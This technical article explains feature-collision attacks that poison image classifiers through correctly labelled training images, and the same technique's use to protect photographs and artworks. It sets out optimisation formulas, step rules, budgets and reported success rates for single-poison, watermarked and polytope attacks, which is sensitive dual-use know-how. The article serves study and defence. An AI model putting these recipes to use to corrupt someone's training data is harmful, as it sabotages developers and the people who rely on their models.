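# Feature Collision: Poisoning Classifiers and Protecting Images by Imitating a Target's Features

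## What feature collision is and who uses it

Feature collision is a method of altering an image slightly so that a neural network represents it almost exactly as it represents another, chosen image, while people notice little or no change. Researchers first used it to corrupt image classifiers through their training data, and later to protect photographs and artworks whose owners do not want models trained on them. In an early example, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, adjusted the pixels of a small photograph of a frog until its internal representation in a classifier was almost indistinguishable from that of an aeroplane photograph, although the picture still looked like a frog to people.

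### How a network represents an image

An image classifier turns pixels into a label through a series of computations called layers. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, divide these layers into two parts. All the layers before the last form the feature extractor, written Φ here, which turns an image x into a list of numbers called the feature vector, Φ(x). In InceptionV3, a widely used image network, this vector contains 2,048 numbers. The last layer computes a score for each class by multiplying the feature vector by a set of weights for that class, w, and adding a constant, b. The class with the highest score becomes the label.

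The last layer receives only the image's feature vector. If the vectors of two images are a distance d apart, their scores for any class can differ by at most d times the length of that class's w. Images close together in feature space therefore get nearly the same scores, and they also get the same label unless a boundary runs between them. The boundary between two classes is the set of points where their scores are equal. Because the scores are linear, the boundary is flat. It would be a line if feature vectors had two numbers, and it is a higher-dimensional plane if they have 2,048.

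Training makes these distances reflect human categories. Papyan and his co-authors kept training networks long after they classified every training image correctly, and found that the feature vectors of each class gathered around their average. The last layer came close to simply choosing the class with the nearest average. The researchers named this pattern neural collapse, and *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) describes it as well documented in deep networks. However, someone who fits a new last layer to an existing extractor usually leaves the weights and constants free, so the boundary need not fall midway between the averages. The nearest-average rule is therefore a good but inexact guide to where boundaries lie.

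Suppose feature vectors had only two numbers, with frogs clustered around (0, 10) and aeroplanes around (10, 0). Under the nearest-average rule, the boundary is the line where the two numbers are equal. A frog photograph has the vector (1, 9). Feature collision adjusts its pixels until the vector is (9.8, 0.3), close to that of one particular aeroplane. The boundary has not moved and the picture still shows a frog, but the classifier would now label it an aeroplane.

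Such a picture can exist partly because the network compresses its input. InceptionV3 takes in about 268,000 pixel values and keeps 2,048 numbers, so many different pictures must share almost any given feature vector. That alone does not guarantee that one of them looks like the frog. The other reason is that networks rely on faint statistical patterns that human vision discards. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective uses of adversarial alterations, traces this weakness to training itself. Changing those patterns can move an image a long way in feature space while people see hardly any difference.

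### Frozen extractors and full retraining

A colliding image's effect on a model depends heavily on which layers the trainer allows to change. With a frozen extractor, the trainer keeps all the weights of a pretrained Φ fixed and fits only the last layer to the new data. In full retraining, every layer changes, whether training starts from pretrained or random weights. *AdapterTune* (2026) describes both extremes and a middle option, in which the trainer keeps the original weights fixed but inserts small trainable modules, called adapters, into the network.

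A frozen extractor gives the altered frog the same feature vector before and after training, so the frog stays among the aeroplanes and training can only move the boundary. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) lists this rigidity among the drawbacks of training only the last layer, since the model cannot adjust its internal representations to new material. The same rigidity helps someone who plants colliding images. Full retraining changes Φ, so the collision is no longer guaranteed, and the new Φ may well put the altered frog back among the frogs.

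The frozen case is realistic, since recent work still uses frozen feature extractors. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a vision model with seven billion parameters, keeps it frozen in most of its tests, and reports strong performance without retraining it. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025) includes the same arrangement for recognising dividing cells in tissue images. The extractor supplies a vector z, and training fits only the matrix W in y = Wz, where y holds the class scores. Anyone who builds a classifier from a small labelled collection is likely to consider this approach because it takes little computation.

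"Transfer learning" has more than one meaning in this area. Shafahi and colleagues use it for the frozen setting and call full retraining "end-to-end training", but other writers use "transfer learning" for any reuse of a pretrained model, even if all the layers change. When a paper reports success under transfer learning, readers therefore need to check which layers changed. Security researchers also use "transfer" in a largely unrelated sense, for the degree to which a change computed on one network also works on another.

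### Poisoning with correct labels

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines data poisoning as deliberately inserting crafted samples into a training set to manipulate the model's behaviour. It suits an attacker who cannot alter the input that the trained model will receive. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit that email, but can send messages that end up in the filter's training data.

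Feature collision can be used for clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker changes only the content of the training images and every label looks correct to a person who checks it. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to call a certain aeroplane a frog. If he controlled the labels, he could add the aeroplane's photograph to the training set under the label "frog", but a human reviewer would remove it. With feature collision, he instead adds a picture that any reviewer would label "frog" but that lies close to the aeroplane in feature space. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe the intended effect as saturation. With enough "frog" examples around the aeroplane, the training algorithm should assign that whole region to the frog class, including the unaltered aeroplane.

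The attacker doesn't need inside access. He can leave the pictures on a website and wait for a program that collects training data to pick them up. The usual quality control, checking labels by eye, doesn't catch these pictures because their labels are correct.

### The general objective

Every method of this kind solves some version of one problem, which Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of ways to stop models from learning or retaining data, write in nearly this form:

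minimise over δ: Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(t)), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ B

Here x is the image to alter, δ is the change to its pixels, and t is the image to imitate. Dist is a distance between feature vectors, usually the straight-line distance or its square. The goal is to find the small change that brings the features of x as close as possible to those of t. A poisoner solves this problem for each base image, and the survey's protector solves it for every image in the collection.

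B is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the method allows. A larger budget allows a closer collision but leaves more visible traces. Papers measure it differently. One variant in *Poison Frogs!* lets each pixel value change by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020), a system for protecting face photographs, instead limits a perceptual score meant to track how much distortion people notice. The two measures have no common unit, so comparing a budget of 2 on the first with 0.007 on the second doesn't show which change is harder to see.

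The formula contains no term for training. A small distance shows that two images collide on the extractor used to compute δ, but whether a model trained later makes the desired mistake depends on the trainer's choices. Goldblum and colleagues point out that the complete problem has two levels, because it involves choosing the altered images so that the model *trained on them* errs in the intended way. Solving it directly means simulating the training run inside the search, which takes a lot of computation, and they treat feature collision as one of several shortcuts.

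### Attackers, protectors and two meanings of "target"

The same calculation serves people with opposite interests.

| | Poisoning a classifier | Protecting images |
|---|---|---|
| Who alters the images | An attacker | The owner, such as a person in a photograph or an artist |
| Who trains the model | A developer who collects data and does not suspect tampering | A party whose use of the images the owner wants to prevent |
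| What the altering side wants | A wrong label for one chosen image, with normal behaviour elsewhere | Failure on all unaltered images of the person, or failure to reproduce the artist's style |
| Role of the imitated image t | The image that the model should misclassify | A landmark that gives the change a direction |
| What counts as success | Attack success rate: the share of trials in which the chosen image gets the attacker's label | For faces, protection success rate: the share of a person's unaltered test photographs that the model fails to recognise |

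The two success rates are not comparable. An attack trial concerns one image and fails if the model gives that image some third label. A face protection succeeds if the model gives any wrong name, but it has to work across a whole set of photographs. For art, *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) measures success as the share of surveyed artists who judge that the protection disrupted an imitation of someone's style.

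Papers differ on which party they call the attacker. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang and colleagues call the image owner the "protector" and the operator of the unwanted model the "adversary". *Fawkes*, following security research convention, calls the users the "attackers". Under either name, the owner is at a disadvantage in one respect, because she controls the image only until she publishes it. After that, the model's operator can compress it, filter it or retrain on it at any time.

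The term "target" causes the most confusion. In poisoning, the target t is the image the attacker wants misclassified. The altered frogs are labelled "frog" but have features close to those of a particular aeroplane, t. Training on them extends the frog region over that aeroplane, so the classifier labels it a frog.

When feature collision is used to protect images, the target t only provides a location in feature space to move towards, so any sufficiently different face will do. *Fawkes*, by Shan and colleagues, uses the example of Alice, who shifts the features of her photographs towards those of a stranger who looks quite unlike her, then publishes them under her own name. A model trained on these photographs associates "Alice" with the stranger's region of feature space. Her unaltered photographs still fall in her original region, where no training image bears her name, so the model misidentifies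 them as whoever else is nearest. The stranger need not be affected, or even be among the people the model can name.

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), which concerns image generators, uses the terms in another way. To corrupt the word "dog", it alters pictures of dogs so that their features resemble those of cat pictures. It calls the imitated cat picture an "anchor image" and the dog the "targeted" concept. When comparing these papers, it helps to check which image supplies Φ(t) in each one and where the trained model is supposed to go wrong.

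Shafahi and colleagues introduced feature collision in 2018 as an attack on classifiers, and Zhao and colleagues credit them with the first attack of this type. In 2020 a group at the University of Chicago used the idea for protection in Fawkes, which makes small alterations, called cloaks, to face photographs to protect them from unauthorised recognition systems. From 2023 the same laboratory applied the idea to image generators. Glaze cloaks an artist's style, and Nightshade, first posted that October, corrupts what a generator produces for a chosen word in a prompt. Nightshade's makers drew on clean-label poisoning of classifiers and proposed it as a deterrent that content owners could use when their opt-out requests are ignored.

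## Computing a collision and changing a classifier's answer

Shafahi and colleagues compute a poison by solving a slightly different problem from the general one above. They set no limit B on how far the image may change, and put a price on the change instead:

minimise over x: ‖Φ(x) − Φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the target, b now stands for the base image, and the poison is the x with the lowest total. The first term is the feature distance from before, squared. The second is the squared distance between the pixels of x and b, multiplied by a number β that the attacker chooses. For an unaltered frog, the second term is zero but the first is large, and the reverse is true for a copy of the aeroplane. The attacker wants a picture that keeps both terms small.

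### A step towards the target and a step back

The search starts from the base image and repeats two steps. The first moves towards the target's features:

x̂ = x − λ∇‖Φ(x) − Φ(t)‖²

The gradient, ∇, holds one number for each pixel value: the rate at which the squared feature distance grows as that value rises. Subtracting a small multiple λ of the gradient therefore nudges every pixel in the direction that brings the features closer to the target's. The second step goes back towards the base image:

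new x = (x̂ + λβb) / (1 + λβ)

This is a weighted average of x̂ and the base image. If λβ is 0.01, the new picture is about 99% x̂ and 1% base image. Each backward step shrinks every pixel change, but the forward steps restore only those that move the features closer to the target's, so the others fade over many rounds.

The scheme is standard. *A Field Guide to Forward-Backward Splitting with a FASTA Implementation* (Goldstein, Studer and Baraniuk, 2014) explains that it handles the two terms separately, taking a gradient step on the complicated one and solving the simple one exactly. For the objective as written, the guide's general formula gives 2λβ in the backward step where *Poison Frogs!* has λβ, so the published procedure solves the problem with β halved. The method works either way, but the difference matters when copying a value of β from *Poison Frogs!* into another optimiser.

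Goldstein and his co-authors guarantee convergence for convex functions, where any local minimum is also a global minimum. The feature distance of a deep network is not convex, so the search can stall before the images collide. This matters little to the attacker, who can measure the distance and try another base image if it is too large. In their main experiment, Shafahi and his co-authors stopped the search after 1,000 rounds or once the distance fell below 3, a threshold they took from the smallest distance between any two training images.

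### Choosing β, or a hard limit

When β is zero, the search takes no account of appearance, and when β is very large, the result barely differs from the base image. The attacker tunes β between these extremes until the picture would fool a person who is not looking for tampering. No single value suits every image, because ‖x − b‖² adds up over all the pixels and a large picture has more of them. For photographs of differing sizes, the team set β to 0.25 × 2048²/dim², where 2,048 is the length of the feature vector and dim is the dimensionality of the base image. This makes the penalty for each unit of change smaller in larger pictures. The team also found that base images with a higher resolution needed fewer rounds.

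Even with a penalty, the image with the lowest total may be badly distorted if the features are hard to match. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) re-created several poisoning attacks under common conditions and showed one case in which this objective made a photograph of a cat unrecognisable. They object to calling such an attack "clean-label", since a human checker would have no reason to accept the label.

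The attacker can instead replace the penalty with a hard limit, ε, on how far each pixel value may move from the base image. After the same gradient step, the attacker clips any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge of that range. With a limit of 2, a value that started at 100 and moved to 105 is reset to 102. This is the same two-step scheme, except that the backward step picks the nearest permitted image instead of averaging with the base. Unlike the penalty, which tolerates a large change in a few pixels if the rest stay the same, the limit allows every pixel to change, but only slightly.

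*Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) solved the pixel-limited version before *Poison Frogs!*, using an off-the-shelf optimiser to study how networks represent images. Sabour and colleagues let each pixel value move by at most 10 out of 255 and tried 100 random pairs of photographs. The network gave the altered image the label of the imitated one in 95 cases and never kept the original label. In a larger set of more than 20,000 pairs, with a limit of only 5, the search cut the feature distance by at least a fifth in 99.9% of cases. An attacker can therefore make almost any two pictures collide, at least on a network whose weights they know. *Poison Frogs!* later trained a network on such images, which Sabour and colleagues had not done.

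A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018), which published its reviews with the paper, points to an attack by Suciu and co-workers from the same year that also made poisons resemble the target in features and a harmless image in pixels. Shafahi and his co-authors reply in their paper that the earlier attack needed poisons to make up at least 12.5% of every batch of training images, which an outsider could hardly arrange.

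### An illustration with a single linear feature

A simplified case shows why such small changes can go so far. Suppose the extractor computes just one number, a weighted sum of the pixel values: Φ(x) = a·x, where a holds one weight per pixel value. Let g be the gap between the target's feature and the base image's, and let δ = x − b be the change. The objective becomes

(g − a·δ)² + β‖δ‖²

At the minimum the derivative with respect to δ is zero, which gives βδ = a(g − a·δ). The best change is therefore proportional to a: each pixel moves in proportion to its weight. Solving for the size gives

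δ = a·g / (β + ‖a‖²), with a remaining gap of g·β / (β + ‖a‖²)

The key quantity is ‖a‖², the sum of the squared weights, which grows with the number of pixels. In the table, every weight is 0.1, the gap is 10, β is 0.25 and pixel values range from 0 to 1. The middle row has as many inputs as a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, and the last row has as many as InceptionV3 takes.

| Inputs | ‖a‖² | Change in each pixel value | The same on a 0–255 scale | Remaining gap |
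|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.48 | 1.37 | 349 | 3.42 |
| 3,072 | 30.72 | 0.032 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 268,203 | 2,682 | 0.0004 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

With 48 inputs, each value would have to move by 1.37, which is impossible because the whole range is 1. With 3,072 inputs, shifting each value by about 8 levels out of 255 closes more than 99% of the gap. The search closes the gap quickly. With λ at 0.01, the first round moves each pixel by 0.02 and cuts the gap from 10 to about 3.9, and the next two rounds cut it to about 1.5 and then 0.6.

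The change works because every pixel's contribution has the same sign. Each is only 0.1 × 0.032, but all 3,072 add up to 9.9. If each pixel moved by the same amount in a random direction, most of the contributions would cancel and the feature would typically shift by about 0.18. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue more generally that if every input may move by ε, and n weights have an average size of m, the output can move by ε·m·n. This grows with the number of inputs even though ε stays the same, so in a picture with enough pixels, changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the feature.

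This example is only an illustration. A real extractor such as InceptionV3 is not linear, a collision must match all 2,048 of its features with one set of pixel changes, and its weights need not stay at 0.1 as pictures get larger. Goodfellow and his co-authors argue that practical networks still behave linearly enough for the reasoning to apply, because designers choose components that are easy to train, and those tend to be close to linear. The results of Sabour's team fit that view.

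### Why a frozen extractor is vulnerable

A frozen extractor keeps the poison next to the target, so the training algorithm can fit the poison's label, "frog", only by moving the boundary until the poison lies on the frog side. The target is not in the training set, so training does not penalize misclassifying it. If the target is closer to the poison than the poison is to the new boundary, the target must be on the frog side too. A tight collision puts the target close to the poison, and training moves the boundary farther from the poison. This happens because the usual training loss keeps falling as the margin widens, even after an example is on the correct side.

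Training can move the boundary past the poison without misclassifying many other aeroplanes, because real feature vectors contain many numbers and some of them reflect what is peculiar to one photograph. This is not possible in the earlier example with two numbers per image, because the poison at (9.8, 0.3) sits in the middle of the aeroplanes and no straight line can separate it from all of them. Suppose a third number is close to 0 for ordinary training pictures but 5 for the target. The poison copies the target's whole vector, so its third number is also about 5. Suppose also that, before training on the poison, the classifier subtracts the first number from the second and answers "frog" if the result is positive. An ordinary aeroplane scores −10, the target −10 and the poison −9.5. Training on the poison can then give the third number a weight of 2.4. This raises the poison's score to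 2.5 and the target's to 2, so both are classified as frogs, while the ordinary aeroplane stays at −10.

The boundary has turned in a direction along which the clean data hardly vary. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove a related result for attacks that plant a hidden trigger. If clean data have no spread along the poison's direction, a linear classifier trained with the poison gives the same answers on clean data as one trained without it. Their attacker chooses the poison's label and later adds the trigger to the inputs he wants misclassified, so the theorem does not cover *Poison Frogs!* directly. But it explains how a single example can turn a boundary noticeably without a visible change in the usual test accuracy.

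### The dog-versus-fish test

Shafahi and his co-authors tested the frozen case on InceptionV3, using 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish from ImageNet as training data. After removing test images that also appeared in the training set, they had 698 dogs and 401 fish for testing. With each of these 1,099 images as the target in turn, they computed a single poison from a picture of the other animal, added it to the training set with its correct label, and trained a new last layer from random weights.

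All 1,099 attacks succeeded, and the classifiers' median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%. Overall test accuracy started at 99.5% and fell by 0.2% on average and 0.4% at worst. On a test set of this size, 0.2% is about two pictures, one of which is presumably the target, so a developer who compared accuracy before and after would see nothing to worry about.

The angle between the weight vectors of the clean and poisoned last layers averaged 23 degrees. Most of the turn happened in the first pass through the training data, so the attack probably does not depend on a precise training length. A vector that turns by 23 degrees keeps about 92% of its length along its old direction, which fits with the small loss of accuracy. When the team replaced the penalty with a hard limit of 2 levels out of 255, the success rate stayed at 100%.

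The paper explains that much of the perfect score is due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 weights to fit and only 1,801 training examples, counting the poison. With more weights than examples, the layer can fit every example exactly, wherever they lie in feature space, provided that no feature vector is a weighted sum of the others. The paper's stated condition, that there are no duplicate images, is a little too weak. A version with 900 cats added had more examples than features, but still fewer examples than the 6,144 weights of the three classes together. The attack still succeeded on all 100 targets tried, and training reduced the training error almost to zero.

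An auditor can roughly check a frozen classifier's vulnerability by comparing the number of training examples with the length of the feature vector. If there are fewer examples than features, one poison may be enough to change the classifier's answer. As the training set grows, more clean examples constrain the decision boundary, making it harder to move. In the benchmark that Schwarzschild's team later built, with 2,500 training images and ten classes, 25 poisons succeeded in only 22% of trials.

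The paper compares its 100% with the 57% that Koh and Liang (2017) reached on the same task and network in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Their method estimates how a small change to one training image would alter the trained model's error on the target, and adjusts the image accordingly. They flipped 335 of 591 test pictures with one altered training image, 77% with two, and all but one picture with ten. But they worked under a much stricter limit, because their altered images had to round to the same 8-bit values as the originals, so an ordinary image file would have stored the two identically. One of the NIPS reviewers called the comparison misleading for this kind of reason. Both results show that a frozen extractor is vulnerable, but they are weak evidence about which method is better.

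Both attacks also assume that the attacker knows the extractor exactly. Two of the three reviewers considered this a strong assumption. Goldblum and colleagues find it realistic because many developers start from the same few public models. The assumption has remained the convention. *SAGE* (2026), a method for cleaning poisoned training sets, uses feature collision as a test case and gives the attacker the pretrained extractor.

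An example on the web page accompanying the University of Maryland's *Poison Frogs! Targeted Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) shows where such an attack might happen. A company asks its staff to submit photographs for a face recognition system that controls entry, and one employee submits a poisoned picture of herself. The picture is correctly labeled as her, and the set of pictures is small.

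### Why full retraining undoes a single collision

For full retraining, the team switched to a small version of AlexNet, an early image network, and to CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 training pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. They started from pretrained weights and trained every layer for ten more passes at a very low learning rate. This is a mild form of full retraining because the network starts with the same extractor the attacker used.

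Even so, a single poison frog failed. To see why, the team plotted each feature vector in two dimensions, with one axis running from the average aeroplane to the average frog. Before retraining, the poison lay on top of the target aeroplane, so the search had worked. After retraining, the boundary had hardly moved, the poison was back among the frogs, and the target was still among the aeroplanes.

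The training algorithm had fitted the poison in another way. The picture still has nearly all of a frog's pixels, and its features resemble an aeroplane's only because the early layers respond too strongly to certain faint patterns, a flaw that the attacker's search exploits. When those layers are free to change, training on the correctly labelled poison can weaken that response, so the later layers receive features typical of a frog.

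Developers use the same effect deliberately in adversarial training, where they add altered images with their correct labels to the training data so that the network learns to resist such alterations. Training on a single poison frog does this on a small scale. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits this way and cut its error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

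Full retraining makes the attack harder, but how much harder is less clear from *Poison Frogs!* than the explanation suggests. The frozen test used InceptionV3 and large photographs of two animals, while the retraining test used a much smaller network and tiny pictures in ten classes. Two NIPS reviewers asked for better evidence on this point, and one of them asked for both kinds of training on the same data. The poison's movement on the map is direct evidence for the mechanism, but several causes contribute to the gap between the success rates.

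### Fifty poisons with a faint overlay

To stop the network from separating poison and target, the attacker has to give them something in common that training cannot easily remove. Shafahi and his co-authors blend a faint copy of the target into the base image before the search begins:

b ← γt + (1 − γ)b

They call this a watermark and usually set its opacity γ to 0.3. A pixel that is 0.8 in the frog and 0.2 in the aeroplane then becomes 0.62. Unlike the faint patterns that the search adds, the overlay contains the aeroplane's shapes and colours. If the network learned to ignore them, it would also lose what it uses to recognise the target.

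One such picture is still not enough, so the attacker makes about 50, each from a different base image. A network of moderate size often fails to learn features that separate the target from 50 different frogs that all contain a trace of it. Retraining moves the poisons back among the frogs, as before, but this time the target moves with them. The last layer's boundary again turns by only a fraction of a degree. Full retraining therefore moves the target across the boundary, instead of moving the boundary past the target as in the frozen case.

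The team tried between 1 and 70 poisons, with 30 randomly chosen targets for each number, and the attack succeeded more often as the number rose. With 50 poisons, which is 0.1% of the training set, the network labelled about 60% of target birds "dog". A weaker overlay of 20% succeeded less often. For aeroplanes and frogs, the success rate was 53% with random targets and 70% when the team targeted the 50 aeroplanes that the clean network classified correctly but with the least confidence. Such outliers lie far from the other aeroplanes, so fewer training images keep their label from changing.

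The difference between 53% and 70% could be due to chance if the lower figure comes from the usual 30 trials, which would make it 16 successes. Later work supports the idea, though. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained clean networks many times and recorded how often each test image was classified correctly during training. Attacks succeeded 93.83% of the time on average for images with low scores, while the rate for images with high scores fell as low as 47.28% for some classes. They also attacked 100 aeroplane images with a newer method, gradient matching, trying each of the nine possible wrong labels. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the image-label combinations succeeded every time and 17.44% succeeded in fewer than four trials out of ten. An average over random targets is therefore a poor guide to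 any particular image. They recommend that defenders compute these scores in advance and concentrate on the images that are easiest to attack, which requires no knowledge of the attack.

The overlay makes the changes to an image easier to see. Where the frog's pixel is 0.1 and the aeroplane's is 0.9, an opacity of 30% changes the value by 0.24, or 61 levels out of 255, compared with the limit of 2 in the frozen test. The authors judge that people often miss a 30% overlay on pictures this small but notice one of 50%. They concede that the poison frogs don't always look clean and that the poison dogs look better. They argue that a reviewer who doesn't know the target and never sees the poisons side by side has little reason to suspect them. Someone looking through all the frogs together might well notice the same faint aeroplane in 50 of them.

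### Removing one ingredient at a time

The recipe combines the search for a collision, a variety of base images and the overlay. In an attack on one aeroplane image with 50 poisons, the full recipe succeeded, but removing any one part made it fail.

When all 50 poisons came from the same frog, the attack became ordinary adversarial training. The network was trained on many altered versions of one picture with the correct label, so it learned to ignore the alteration. When the poisons had the overlay but no search, they did not start next to the target in feature space, and a faint aeroplane in the background was not enough to change the target's classification. Without the overlay, the poisons started next to the target, but retraining separated them from it, as it had separated the single frog.

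The ablation follows one target, so it shows what went wrong in that case but gives no success rates. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) ran a broader comparison in the same setting and found that feature collision failed without the overlay. One of the NIPS reviewers, however, noted that Suciu's team had reported successful attacks on similar networks with no overlay. In those attacks, poisons made up a large share of every batch, which Shafahi's team considered unrealistic.

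Schwarzschild's team re-ran the 50-poison attack with 100 trials and got a success rate of 92%, higher than the original. They drew base and target classes at random and retrained for 20 passes instead of ten, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The rate fell to 51% when the trainer used data augmentation, the standard practice of randomly flipping and cropping training pictures. When the researchers left training unchanged and mirrored the target image before classifying it, the attack worked only 7% of the time. A collision with one photograph of a physical object is therefore of little use to an attacker who wants to disguise that object, because a camera will never photograph it in exactly the same way twice.

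*MetaPoison* also shows that poisons don't have to collide with the target. It simulates two steps of the trainer's run on an ensemble of 24 networks and adjusts the poisons to make the desired error more likely. In the retraining test from *Poison Frogs!*, it reached 100% success with about 25 poisons and no overlay, although its poisons were far from the target on the map of features. Huang and his co-authors then trained networks from random weights, so the trainer's extractor did not yet exist when the attacker computed the poisons. With 1% of the training set poisoned, *MetaPoison* succeeded in 40 to 90% of trials, depending on the network and the pair of classes. They also tried feature collision on dogs and birds in the same setting, and it never succeeded, whatever the number of poisons.

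## When the trainer's network is unknown

An attacker who doesn't have the trainer's extractor must compute his poisons on a surrogate, a network of his own that he hopes is similar enough for the poisons to transfer. Simple collisions transfer badly. When Schwarzschild and colleagues re-ran the 2018 attack and tested its poisons on ResNet-18, a deeper and more common network than the one used to compute them, the success rate fell from 92% to 4%.

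### Why a collision misses on another network

Two networks can assign the same label to nearly every input and still compute unrelated feature vectors. Their training started from different random weights, so the fortieth number in one vector has no connection with the fortieth in the other, and the vectors may even differ in length. This mismatch would not by itself defeat the attack, which only requires the trainer's network to compute vectors for the poison and the target that are close to each other.

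The difficulty arises because the search changed each pixel according to the surrogate's gradient, and so relied on faint patterns specific to that network's weights. In the linear example from the previous section, the best change δ was proportional to the extractor's weights a and closed almost the whole gap g. The same δ moves the output of a second extractor, with weights a′ of the same length, by a′·δ, which is roughly g times the cosine of the angle between a and a′. If the cosine is 0.3 and the gap is 10, the poison covers only about 3 of the 10 units and stays near the other frogs.

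Some transfer is possible, because networks trained on similar data share some of these weaknesses. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, first tried the obvious remedy of making each poison collide with the target on several surrogates at once. They added up the squared feature distances, dividing each by the squared length of the target's feature vector so that a network with large feature values would not dominate the sum. But every surrogate adds hundreds or thousands of numbers to match, and the search often produced poisons in which the target was visible. When the team used photographs of hooks as poisons and a fish as the target, a fish's tail appeared on one hook and almost a whole fish on another.

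### Surrounding the target

Their alternative, Convex Polytope, uses several poisons and asks less of each. No poison has to match the target. The target's feature vector only has to be a weighted average of the poisons' vectors, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The possible averages of two points form the line segment between them, those of three points fill a triangle, and those of more points fill a many-cornered solid called a convex polytope. The attacker solves

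minimise over xⱼ and cᵢⱼ: Σᵢ ‖Φᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼΦᵢ(xⱼ)‖² / ‖Φᵢ(t)‖²

subject to cᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ cᵢⱼ = 1, with every pixel of xⱼ within ε of its base image

where i numbers the surrogates and j the poisons. Each surrogate has its own weights c, so the target may lie in a different part of the polytope on each one. The search alternates between two tasks. With the pictures fixed, it finds the best weights by the same forward-backward scheme as before. It then takes one gradient step on the pictures and clips them to the pixel limit.

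Suppose the poisons are pictures of ships. For any linear classifier, let s(z) be the amount by which the "ship" score of a feature vector z exceeds its score for some other class. If the classifier labels every poison "ship", then

s(Φ(t)) = Σⱼ cⱼ s(Φ(xⱼ)) > 0

The equality holds because s is linear apart from a constant, and the weights add up to 1. The same is true for every other class, so the classifier must classify the target as a ship too. Zhu and his co-authors also prove the converse, that if the target lies outside the polytope, some linear classifier can separate it from all the poisons.

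Suppose a target is at (0, 0) and three poisons are at (4, 0), (−2, 3) and (−2, −3). With weights of one third each, the poisons average to (0, 0). A linear score has the form s = pz₁ + qz₂ + a, so the poisons score 4p + a, −2p + 3q + a and −2p − 3q + a. These scores add up to 3a and the target scores a, so if all three poisons score above zero, the target does too. No straight line can therefore separate the three poisons from the target, even though the nearest poison is 3.6 units away.

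With a single poison, the only possible weight is 1, so the objective becomes the distance between the poison's and the target's feature vectors, which is simple collision. A single poison at (0.5, 0) is much closer to the target than any corner of the triangle is, but a line through z₁ = 0.25 separates the poison from the target.

The guarantee holds only on an extractor where the target lies inside the polytope. Five poisons span at most four dimensions, while feature vectors have hundreds, so on an unseen network the target will almost always lie at least slightly outside. Zhu and his co-authors argue that the polytope still helps, because if the attack tolerates an error of up to ρ, the target can be anywhere within ρ of the polytope, a larger region than the points within ρ of one poison.

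### Several surrogates and dropout

Poisons that work on more surrogates are more likely to work on the trainer's network too, but each surrogate takes up memory and computing time. The team used dropout to get more variety from a limited number of surrogates. Dropout switches off each neuron at random with probability p and multiplies the output of the rest by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average unchanged. It is normally a training aid, but here the attacker leaves it on while computing the poisons, so every round of the search uses a slightly different version of each surrogate.

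To test the attack, Zhu and his co-authors pretrained networks on 48,000 pictures from CIFAR-10. The simulated trainer then kept the extractor frozen and fitted a new last layer to 500 other pictures, five of which were poisoned ships. Each attack aimed to have one particular frog classified as a ship, and the team repeated the test with 50 different frogs. The attacker used 18 surrogates, made from six network designs with three dropout rates each. The trainer used either one of those designs with different weights or one of two designs that the attacker had not used. The attack could change each pixel value by up to a tenth of its range, about 25 levels out of 255.

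Colliding on all the surrogates at once never succeeded more than half the time on any of the eight networks, whereas Convex Polytope reached about half or more on most of them. Schwarzschild's team objects that the original comparison was uneven, because the collisions used a penalty on pixel changes and the polytope attack used a hard limit. In their own tests, with 2,500 training pictures and several surrogate designs for both attacks, the ranking depended on the number of poisons:

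| Poisons | Collision, unseen networks | Convex Polytope, unseen networks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.5% | 22% |
| 100 | 33% | 28% |
| 250 | 69% | 37% |

A likely reason is that a polytope with 250 corners can contain the target even when most corners are far from it, whereas collision brings all 250 poisons close to it. With only one surrogate, 250 colliding poisons succeeded in 17% of trials on unseen networks. Much of the transfer therefore came from using several surrogates.

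Full retraining, in which the trainer updates every layer, again defeated nearly every attack when Convex Polytope used only the final features. When Zhu's team applied the objective to the outputs of several layers at once, the success rate rose above 60% on each of the four network designs represented among the surrogates. GoogLeNet, whose structure differs more from those four, remained hard to attack.

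### Putting the target at the centre

Once the target is inside the polytope, moving it further in does not lower Convex Polytope's objective. In the triangle above, a target at (−1.9, 0) has an objective of zero, just like one at (0, 0), but it is only 0.1 from the nearest edge instead of 1.8. A small difference between the surrogate and the trainer's network could push it out. The weights for the target at (−1.9, 0) are also very uneven, with less than 2% on the poison at (4, 0).

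Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, fix all the weights at 1/k, where k is the number of poisons:

minimise over xⱼ: Σᵢ ‖Φᵢ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ Φᵢ(xⱼ)‖² / ‖Φᵢ(t)‖²

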